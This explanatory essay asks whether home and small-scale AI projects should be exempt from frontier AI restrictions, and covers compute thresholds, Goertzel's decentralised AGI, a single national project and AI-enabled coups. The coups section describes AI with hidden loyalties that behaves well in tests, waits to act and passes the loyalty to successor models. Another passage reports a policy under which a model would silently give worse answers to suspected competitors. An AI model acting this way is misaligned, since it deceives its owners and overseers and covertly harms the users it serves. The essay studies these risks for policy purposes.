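# Should small-scale and home-run AI development be exempt from restrictions on frontier projects?

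## What counts as small AI development, and what it might be exempt from

Laws that restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually exempt projects below a set amount of computing, money or hardware, so students, hobbyists and small companies can carry on as before. The first such limit to take effect came in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about very large training projects. The European Union adopted a limit in 2024, and California's legislature passed a bill with one the same year, but the governor vetoed it. Some later proposals are much stricter, including a draft treaty that would forbid most large-scale training, so it matters more whom they exempt.

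Two fears lie behind the argument over small projects, and some people hold both. People who fear concentrated development worry that a few companies or governments will control the most capable AI, and they tend to see home-run and open projects as a counterweight worth protecting. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. People who fear loss of control worry that an AI system will act against its makers' wishes and that nobody will be able to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft treaty, says in its *Summary* of the treaty that if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, whatever the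 project's size.

### What people do with AI at home

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means feeding the model data and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Most people who tinker with AI at home never train anything. They download and run open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, had a 27-billion-parameter model called Qwen 3.8 working on a laptop in November 2026. Running a model adds nothing to the computing used to train it, so a law that counts only training does not cover someone who just runs a model on a laptop. A company with hundreds of millions of users, however, can in time use far more computing to run a model than to train it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article.

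Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually to adapt it to a task or change its behavior. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say it usually takes about 1% of the computing used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. The largest share they knew of was about 14%. Those figures predate the large amounts of computing that leading laboratories now devote to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, but they are a fair guide to what a small developer does. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, including fine-tuning, can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

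So the home tuner starts from a model whose expensive part somebody else has paid for, and a law that counts training has to say whose training it was. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had an answer. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP had made a new covered model, and anyone who used less had made a derivative of the old one. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step by a chip.)

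Most of these laws focus on training models from scratch. People also do this at home with very small models, mostly to learn how it works.

Small-scale development can also include using AI agents, programs built around a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level, into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research. An agent can help with both, and anyone with a subscription can use one for either. Anthropic's evidence comes from work inside the company, on the company's hardware, so it is a poor guide to what a hobbyist could achieve with the same agents. But a hobbyist's work could produce a training method rather than a model, and a good method lowers the cost of training for everyone who learns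 of it. Measuring only the hobbyist's own training would miss that effect. To address it, MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into methods that would sharply reduce the computing needed to train general-purpose AI.

### Reports, licences, bans and building halts

The lightest restriction is a duty to report. Under Executive Order 14110, a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model's weights, and hand over the results of its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

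A licensing rule requires the developer to get permission before going ahead. A cap or ban prohibits some training altogether. MIRI's draft treaty has elements of both. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need inspectors' approval, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned, except for specialised ones that the treaty's technical body might authorise. A halt to construction stops new data centres but doesn't restrict existing models and machines. It would affect someone with a gaming PC only indirectly, if rented computing became scarcer or more expensive.

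An exemption from a reporting rule matters much less than an exemption from a ban. If a reporting rule exempts too many people, the government loses some information and can lower the threshold the next year. An exemption from a ban lets some people do what the law treats as too dangerous for others, and if the law is right about the danger, a single bad exemption may be enough to defeat the ban's purpose. Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and say that these thresholds spare less well-resourced developers. They also say that a threshold alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. Their argument for the filter is good, but it doesn't automatically apply to a ban.

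A cap on training compute restricts only large projects, whoever runs them. Strictly speaking, it exempts no developer, since Google and a student may both train models below the cap and neither may train one above it.

### Measuring the model, the facility or the developer

A model threshold is a legal cutoff based on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. A facility threshold is based on the size of a cluster or data centre, measured in chips, megawatts or FLOP per second. A developer threshold is based on the size of the organisation, measured by spending or revenue.

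FLOP, a total amount of computation, is easily confused with FLOP per second, a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the first to the distance a car has travelled and the second to its speed. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold in FLOP for training runs and another in FLOP per second for computing clusters. Heim and Koessler note that the cluster threshold applied to merely possessing the hardware, which its owner might use to train or run models.

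The same project can be small by one measure and large by another. A university that owns a big cluster but trains only small models could exceed a facility threshold while staying far below a model threshold. A rich company that fine-tunes other developers' models is large only by financial measures, while volunteers who pool their computers over the internet might one day train a large model with no facility or revenue. Model thresholds also miss much of a big developer's work, because estimates of training compute typically cover the final run and exclude the experiments before it. Final training runs used less than half of research compute at three companies for which Epoch AI had figures.

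Training compute is harder for outsiders to determine than a company's revenue, which they can look up, or the size of a data centre, which they can estimate from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, complains that AI companies know the figure for each of their models and could publish it right away. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers the figure from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error that can put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold.

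One recent proposal would set limits without regard to a project's size. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, presents the company's own loss curve and lists drawbacks. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. If lawmakers used such a limit, it would also apply to a student who reached a very low loss on a handful of chips.

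### How much computing a threshold represents

Four numbers give the training compute of a model:

training compute = chips × FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the training run really gets, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Take one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, at 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the chip gets through

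10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

At that rate, reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 800 chip-years, which could be 800 chips running for a year or 9,600 running for a month. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 8,000 chip-years.

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours, or about 28,000 chip-years. For that amount of chip time, the formula gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch's own figure is about 5 × 10^26. The two agree fairly well, given that the 40% is an assumption, that an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that Epoch had to rely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

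In the same estimate, Epoch assumes that renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour. At that rate, a chip-year costs about $17,500, a 10^25 training run about $14 million and a 10^26 run about $140 million. The estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold works out to around $42 million, far beyond the means of anyone working at home.

### From a gaming PC to the largest data centre

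Analysts compare machines of different makes in H100-equivalents, a unit Epoch AI defines as the peak performance of one H100. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, and that 16 of them, which cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, make a cluster about the size of one at a well-funded university laboratory. The draft treaty would set its facility threshold at the same number. At the large end, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Memphis data centre of that name held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. The table applies the formula to each, at 40% utilisation.

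| Hardware | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer or gaming PC | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 to 4 × 10^21 | 2,400 to 8,000 years | 24,000 to 80,000 years |
| One H100 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 800 years | 8,000 years |
| University cluster | 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 50 years | 500 years |
| Leading data centre, mid-2024 | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3 days | 29 days |
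| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1.1 million | 1.4 × 10^28 | 6 hours | 2.6 days |

The table overstates what both the gaming PC and the data centre can do in practice. A large model doesn't fit in a gaming PC's memory, no matter how long the PC runs, and a data centre rarely gives all its chips to one training run. The table also leaves out companies that rent hundreds or thousands of chips. A firm with 1,000 rented H100s would pass 10^25 in under ten months. A gaming PC is small on any definition, but laws can reasonably differ on whether that firm is.

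A facility threshold in megawatts can rank data centres differently from one in FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946. (The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average.) But by Epoch's count New Carlisle has only about 700,000 H100-equivalents, well short of Colossus 2. The 16-chip university cluster needs about 23 kilowatts by Epoch's figures for chip and server power, far below any threshold set in tens of megawatts.

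The leading models used less training compute than many people had assumed. Grok 4 is the largest training run on Epoch's public list. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases much less. He said these included models that had advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more. A fair estimate for leading models in late 2026 is therefore from somewhat under 10^26 to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

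The effect of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. As budgets grow, more models cross it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. As methods improve, models below the threshold can also do more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held and the methods reached universities, then in a little under seven years the 16-chip cluster could do in one year what takes 10^26 FLOP today.

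Anthropic's disclosure struck backslashN as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, since dangerous training might soon fit on unmonitored hardware. Nesov replied that whether it was depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP to train even with 2026 methods, or five centuries on the university cluster.

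## Goertzel's decentralised AGI projects

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. He wants a global network of volunteers and small organisations to build it, rather than a company or an army. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls heading research in the early 2000s at the organisation that later became MIRI, and leaving over friendly but fundamental disagreements. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET to run AI on computers that no single party controls. His projects are an obvious candidate for more lenient treatment if the law should distinguish between AGI projects by who is behind them.

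### What the projects build

The main software is Hyperon, which stores its knowledge in one large graph of linked facts and programs. Several kinds of AI read and rewrite that graph, including neural networks, a logic engine that reasons with uncertain statements, and an evolutionary method that proposes small programs and keeps those that work. Language models can be one component. In *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) likens them to a lobe of the brain that recognises patterns.

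Commercial neural networks learn by backpropagation, which at large scale means training the whole network at once. Goertzel prefers predictive coding, which lets each part of a network learn separately, so ordinary computers in many places could share the work. He says in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that Hyperon therefore does not need giant data centres. SingularityNET's platform would coordinate the machines, later joined by ASI Chain, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep and nobody owns). If this worked, a legal limit on the size of data centres would not restrict the project.

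This work has so far succeeded only on a small scale. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview from about autumn 2025, Goertzel said that nobody had yet made predictive coding work at a huge scale, and that the researchers who attend his yearly AGI conference had no amazing products to show. They did have small demonstrations, such as his own team's logic engine proposing biological hypotheses from a database. He is more upbeat in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, though the essay gives no test results. He reports that Hyperon now has scalable infrastructure and that his team's OmegaClaw agents can revise their own code, and he expects to outperform the big companies' language models in some practical ways before long.

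### Tokens, votes and money

SingularityNET raised its first money, about $36 million, by selling crypto-tokens in December 2017. In 2024 it formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, and the three agreed to merge their tokens. Ocean Protocol left the alliance in October 2025.

Goertzel wants the members of ASI Chain to govern it together. Votes would depend partly on reputation, and a constitution would limit what the majority could do. He acknowledges that rich participants distort open projects and that large token holders can capture a system that weights votes by stake. He calls robust shared government "a design goal, not a guarantee". Exempting ASI Chain because of its democratic governance would, for now, mean relying largely on a plan.

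The sums involved are small by the industry's standards. SingularityNET announced a $53 million investment programme in July 2024. *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (Turner, 2026) describes another nonprofit's $42 million programme of grants and investments for people building AGI in the open. Together, the programmes come to less than a fifth of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4.

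### The argument

Goertzel makes his case over several essays. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. AGI is coming soon, and no pause can stop it, because it won't need a large and visible data centre.
2. What an AGI comes to value depends on its design, on who controls it and on the work it does early in its life.
3. Companies ultimately serve their shareholders, and states their own dominance. A network that many people govern serves some blend of its members' aims.
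4. Outsiders can inspect an open network and correct it, which they can't do with a closed laboratory.
5. Anyone who copies the code and leaves can't take the rest of the network along, so the copy falls behind.
6. A well-designed open network is therefore the safest way to build AGI.

Goertzel uses this to argue against restricting anyone. When the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training bigger language models, he answered that open projects should "take up the challenge and move faster than Big Tech". His conclusion supports an exemption only if officials can tell a democratised project from one that seeks dominance before either causes harm.

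The claim about data centres is the shakiest on the list. It depends on methods that nobody has shown at scale, and Goertzel's predictions about the rival method have been poor. In 2023 he wrote that language models could not become AGI, and that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would almost certainly still be unable to leap far beyond their training data. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, gives GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Goertzel has a partial defence, since he pointed out in the 2025 interview that leading chatbots were already more than language models because their makers had coupled them to code interpreters and proof checkers. But those companies still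 own the large clusters, and as long as they do, a compute threshold does apply to frontier projects.

If Goertzel is right about the hardware, a hostile group could also run an AGI on ordinary computers, and safety would depend on its copy falling behind the network. He admits that this might not be enough. He imagines terrorists with a system a tenth as intelligent as the network, who need to succeed only once, with one engineered pathogen, while the defenders must prepare for every kind of attack. He also grants that a determined state might rebuild much of the network's advantage for itself. As a remedy, he proposes a cryptographic technique meant to make the network hard to copy.

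### What a regulator could check

In an abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Goertzel identifies decentralised AGI by its openness, diverse values, economic inclusion and shared decisions about major upgrades. A law would need to rely on facts an official can look up. The table lists five possible criteria and what an official could learn from each before a project had done any harm.

| Mark | What an official could check in advance | How the check could fail |
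|---|---|---|
| Motive | Charter and public statements | Founders can write what they like, and can change their minds |
| Spread of control | Shareholders, voting rules, token balances | One person can hold tokens under many names, or a few programmers may decide every upgrade |
| Open code and weights | Whether anyone can download them | Weights don't exist until training ends, and the developer may keep the next model private |
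| Who benefits | Ownership and rules on profit | Most of the benefit, or harm, comes after release |
| Size | Chips, electricity, spending | A small project can have bad aims or a better method |

People who worry about domination care most about a developer's motive, which is also the hardest criterion to check. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) describes evil as something that happens to people, companies and nations under pressure, and says it has happened to him more than once. He thinks people also tell themselves flattering stories about why they act. If he is right, even an honest founder's statement of purpose is weak evidence, and an exemption based on it could be out of date within a year.

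Spreading the benefits of AI more widely can also leave it no easier to control, as a dispute over public ownership showed in 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI's wealth should go to everyone because AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity. His bill would levy a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds, nearly $7 trillion by his estimate, into a fund under an independent commission (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he too wanted the public to hold equity, though not half (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). Such a fund would greatly change who gains from OpenAI, but it wouldn't by itself make any of the company's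 models easier to control.

A public laboratory raises a different problem for Goertzel's categories. The Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) summarises a counter-proposal from two of the center's affiliates, including the security expert Bruce Schneier. They want governments to develop and run AI models through public institutions under democratic control. Goertzel would expect such a state project to serve the state's dominance, but voters might have more control over it than small token holders have over a blockchain.

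### Projects that pass some tests and fail others

Meta has published the weights of several generations of Llama models, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the company's votes. The releases are open, but control is plainly not democratised. In 2026 Zuckerberg argued for widely shared AI in a 6,500-word manifesto, "The Future is for Everyone". Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) backs the idea but calls him the last person to trust with it. Goertzel doesn't think open weights are enough either. Anyone can fine-tune away such a model's safety training and run it alone, and he counts a swarm of opaque open-weight models among the dangerous outcomes, along with the closed corporate laboratory.

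OpenAI is the hardest case for basing exemptions on a developer's motives. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. Elon Musk, an early funder, said the next year that they had done so to spread AI technology widely, "so it doesn’t get concentrated in the hands of a few". An official who went by stated aims would readily have exempted it. But less than a month after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told Musk in a private email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building the technology. OpenAI released that email only in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

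The organisation added a profit-making arm in 2019 and took billions of dollars from Microsoft. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose along with profit. The nonprofit foundation kept a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint the board, and Microsoft held about 27%. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Altman was looking towards a stock market listing later that year.

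It is hard to say when OpenAI should have lost an exemption. The company explained each change as serving its original mission, and a nonprofit still formally controls it. An official who looked only at the legal structure could have kept renewing the exemption while OpenAI became one of the leading frontier developers.

SingularityNET's own hardware plans would be hard to fit under an exemption for small-scale projects. Data Center Dynamics reported that half of the $53 million would go on a first phase, which included a modular supercomputer for decentralised AGI research and other data centres. At MIRI's rough price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, that half would buy about 850 chips if none of it went on buildings or power. In a year, those chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold. The cluster would be small compared with Colossus 2, but it would be more than fifty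 times the size of the university cluster compared earlier, and it would not be home-run. Even if many people vote on the software, the owner of the building can switch the machines off or refuse to do so.

A lone developer with hostile aims may belong to no company or government, own only a couple of chips and even publish the code. Such a person would meet a size test for exemption and possibly an openness test, and has no shareholders to enrich. The only reason to refuse the exemption would be the motive, which nobody else knows. Goertzel can't dismiss this case by saying that small systems are weak, because he told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that AI below the human level could also kill everybody. His example was a faulty coding agent connected to the American military's weapons.

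### Ownership and control of the system

People who fear loss of control object that if an AGI's builders don't know how to control it, giving a million owners a vote on its orders won't ensure that it obeys them. Goertzel replies that diverse owners make narrow and destructive goals less likely, and that open development is safer for much the same reasons as open-source software. He told Shapira that he had also tried to convince himself that a superintelligence will tend towards compassion even if it starts out nasty, but hadn't quite managed it.

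The comparison with software is only partly sound. Volunteers find faults in open-source programs because they can read the code and know what a fault looks like, but nobody can read a neural network's weights that way. If Hyperon works, it would have an advantage, since people could follow its chains of logic and look up what it has stored. Its neural components would still be as opaque as those of any other system. Thousands of members would also have to understand and vote on upgrades as they happened, and Goertzel wrote in 2023 that an AGI with the skills of a smart human engineer should need a few years at most to improve itself radically.

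Those who fear concentrated power make a good case that openness limits what any owner can do with a system, including using it to seize power. People can inspect an open system, copy it and carry on without its founders, whereas a company can hide what its model does and cut off anyone who objects. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk and denies that frontier AI is a natural monopoly. Goertzel adds that frightened governments may write rules that hand the technology to a small elite, or drive the work underground to the least scrupulous developers. A law that stopped open projects and licensed three large companies would deserve that criticism.

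But Goertzel's safety argument partly undermines this answer. He wants copies to be much weaker than the network, so that a hostile group gains little by making one. Honest members who left because the large token holders had taken over would then also have a copy too weak to compete. If copies were as good as the original, these members could leave with a working system, but so could the terrorists in his example.

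Inspection is the more useful part of the case for openness, because officials can arrange it without judging anyone's motives, and companies can submit to it as well as decentralised networks can. A lawmaker who accepts Goertzel's argument on this point could reduce reporting duties for any developer that opens its code, training records and weights to outside examiners. Such access would be a weak reason to exempt a developer from a ban on systems too dangerous to build, unless the examiners could recognise such a system before it ran.

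## The proposal for a single Western AGI project

Goertzel hopes that thousands of owners will build AGI together. Others have proposed or predicted that America's AGI work will instead be merged into one national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that this would happen between late 2026 and 2028. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes his forecast, quoting his description of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location while a trillion-dollar cluster is built in record time. The essay points out that electricity was also essential to armies, but nobody ran a Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs) to develop it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. In late 2026 the leading American laboratories were still separate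 companies.

If concentrated development is the main danger, merging the AGI projects should be about the worst plan. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where "Western" mostly means American. The version on the forum LessWrong defines centralising as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader.

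### Racing, security and power under one project

When several projects compete, each has a reason to move before its rivals and to skimp on safety. Merging the Western projects would end competition between them, but Forethought expects this to help less than it might seem, because teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies down even without a merger. Competitors also have some good incentives, such as to expose faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible.

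A single project could either increase or reduce racing with China. Pooling all the chips would probably speed up American work, and a bigger lead could reduce racing, since a country far ahead could pause while its AI is passing from human level to superintelligence without being overtaken. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan. One large project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause during that transition.

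The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but its model weights would be more valuable to steal. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep the weights from ordinary thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would try harder. Security is the only part of the analysis that bears directly on small actors, because a group without a large cluster could get a frontier model through stolen weights.

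A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would hold more resources than any of the separate ones, and no rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models widely and cheaply, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. It would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with, and the country would lose an independent centre of power. A law could require the project to let companies adapt and sell its models, but Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because a powerful project might ignore them.

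Forethought finds it "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad", but its best guess is that a merger would probably do net harm because it would concentrate power. It says this guess could be wrong if the government could secure one project but not several, if regulation failed to slow the companies, or if China lacked the chips to keep up. The guess could also be wrong if the danger of AI escaping control, or of world-ending technologies spreading, outweighed the danger of dictatorship. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who shares MIRI's much more pessimistic view could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer the merger.

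Forethought compares having one large project with having a handful of large projects. It worries a great deal about concentrated power, but it is open to a licensing rule. One of its suggestions for governing several projects well is to require them to get a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also published by Forethought, explains the danger in more detail. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse, strike or warn the public. AI could take over these jobs, and its makers could build it to obey one person. A coup might not need a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the armed forces stayed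 out of it.

The second danger is secret loyalty, which would attract less attention than open loyalty to one person. Someone with enough access to the training process could make a system serve them while it appeared to serve its owner. The system could behave well in every test and wait for an opportunity to act. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later models. An army might then buy equipment that somebody at the laboratory had compromised years earlier.

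The third danger is exclusive access. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead, and its leaders could keep the best models for themselves. They could set huge numbers of copies to work on hacking, weapons, propaganda and political strategy, and nobody outside the project would have a system good enough to detect or resist their plans.

Each danger makes the others worse. Exclusive access, for instance, gives a group the means to hide a loyalty, which could help it gain control of an automated army. A single national project would make all this easier, since it would have no rivals and would work closely with the head of state. Competition isn't complete protection, though. Forethought notes that chief executives in a fierce race might more easily justify skipping the checks that would catch a hidden loyalty.

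No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case rests on the history of ordinary coups and on expectations about future AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that such a case should explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson and colleagues explain the harm well, identifying who could act (heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects) and with what tools. Whether correction would fail is harder to judge, because it depends on how far armies and governments automate before they write rules to prevent abuse.

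Experts take the danger of centralised power seriously but don't treat it as the main risk from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. They gave dangerous capabilities 21.5%, weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, and competition between developers or states 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the order means little. The 18.0% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup, because the category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

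The same experts estimated the risks if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce them. The figure for competition fell by about ten points, to 7%, while the figure for power centralisation fell by only seven, to 11%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it. That is a good reason to give it its own remedies, but the other dangers remain just as important, and several don't depend on the size of the developer.

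### What the argument supports

People who fear concentrated power disagree about how to prevent it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the state should take it over because it can't be left with oligarchs. Davidson and colleagues would worry about state control too, since they list heads of state among the people who might attempt a coup.

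Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a third answer. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy under which the company's model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objected to the company's assumption that it had the right to decide, regardless of whether it decided well.

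He proposes a research commons, which would be a shared institution with public and charitable funding, frontier-scale computing, and staff from universities and industry. He compares it to the internet, whose founders kept its basic protocols open even though telecom companies had strong incentives to close them. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and he does not ask for everything to be open. A commons of that size would itself be a frontier developer, so an exemption for small projects would not cover it.

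*AI-Enabled Coups* also proposes duties for powerful organisations. It recommends that developers train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, protect the training process from tampering and share their capabilities with several independent bodies. It also recommends that governments buy AI from more than one supplier. A lawmaker could adopt or reject all of these proposals and still choose whether to exempt home projects.

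Exempting home projects would help against concentration if they could act as a counterweight, but the hardware figures make that doubtful. Matching the Colossus 2 data centre would take roughly 4 million to 11 million gaming PCs, even if linking them over the internet didn't slow them down. Forethought suggests that a leader might have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing of its best one. A rival would then be behind by a factor of ten, while a hobbyist with a single PC is behind by a factor of between one million and ten million.

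Small projects can still make a coup harder in other ways. Someone who runs a good open-weight model at home has a tool that no company can withdraw, and researchers with little money can inspect open-weight models for hidden loyalties. But the hobbyist depends on a larger developer to publish the weights, so the right to download, run and study a model is the one that needs protection here. A law can protect that right without letting anyone train a frontier model.

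Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander can take over. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control of computing offers similar protection only if no one coalition can disable every fallback. Home computers help here because nobody could seize them all at once. But a fallback also has to be strong enough to reverse what the leading project has done. Four laboratories with different owners, different chip suppliers and models close to the leading project's would therefore be a better safeguard than a million laptops.

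### The risk from many actors

The main argument against exempting small projects is that, among a large number of people, somebody will do the worst thing available to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs had been easy to make, Bostrom thinks, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if it meant great harm to themselves.

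The more harm a weapon can do, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if a year's work by the same team could produce a germ able to kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough.

A commenter on Forethought's post applied this to AGI and included accidents, so a disaster could happen without anyone wanting it. The commenter compared each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn that contains both safe and unsafe systems. More projects mean more draws, and the commenter thinks an unsafe system does more harm than a safe one does good, because attacking people is easier than defending them.

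A short calculation shows how numbers matter. Let p be the chance that one project causes a catastrophe in a given year, and n the number of projects. One project avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the projects are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A risk that looks tolerable in any one project becomes nearly certain when enough projects take it. If p is 0.1%, for illustration, five projects give a yearly risk of 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%, and five thousand give 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%.

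The formula assumes that all projects are equally dangerous, that their failures are unrelated and that nobody can stop a catastrophe once it has begun. None of these is likely to be true of AI, and the result for 5,000 projects is very sensitive to all three.

The least plausible assumption is that small projects are as risky as large ones, since a student with one graphics card can't do what a company with a million chips can. If each small project were a thousand times less dangerous than a large one, with an annual risk of 0.0001%, then 5,000 of them would add about 0.5% a year, as much as five large ones. If each were ten thousand times less dangerous, they would add about 0.05%. Whether an exemption is safe therefore depends on both how dangerous a typical small project is and how many people would use the exemption.

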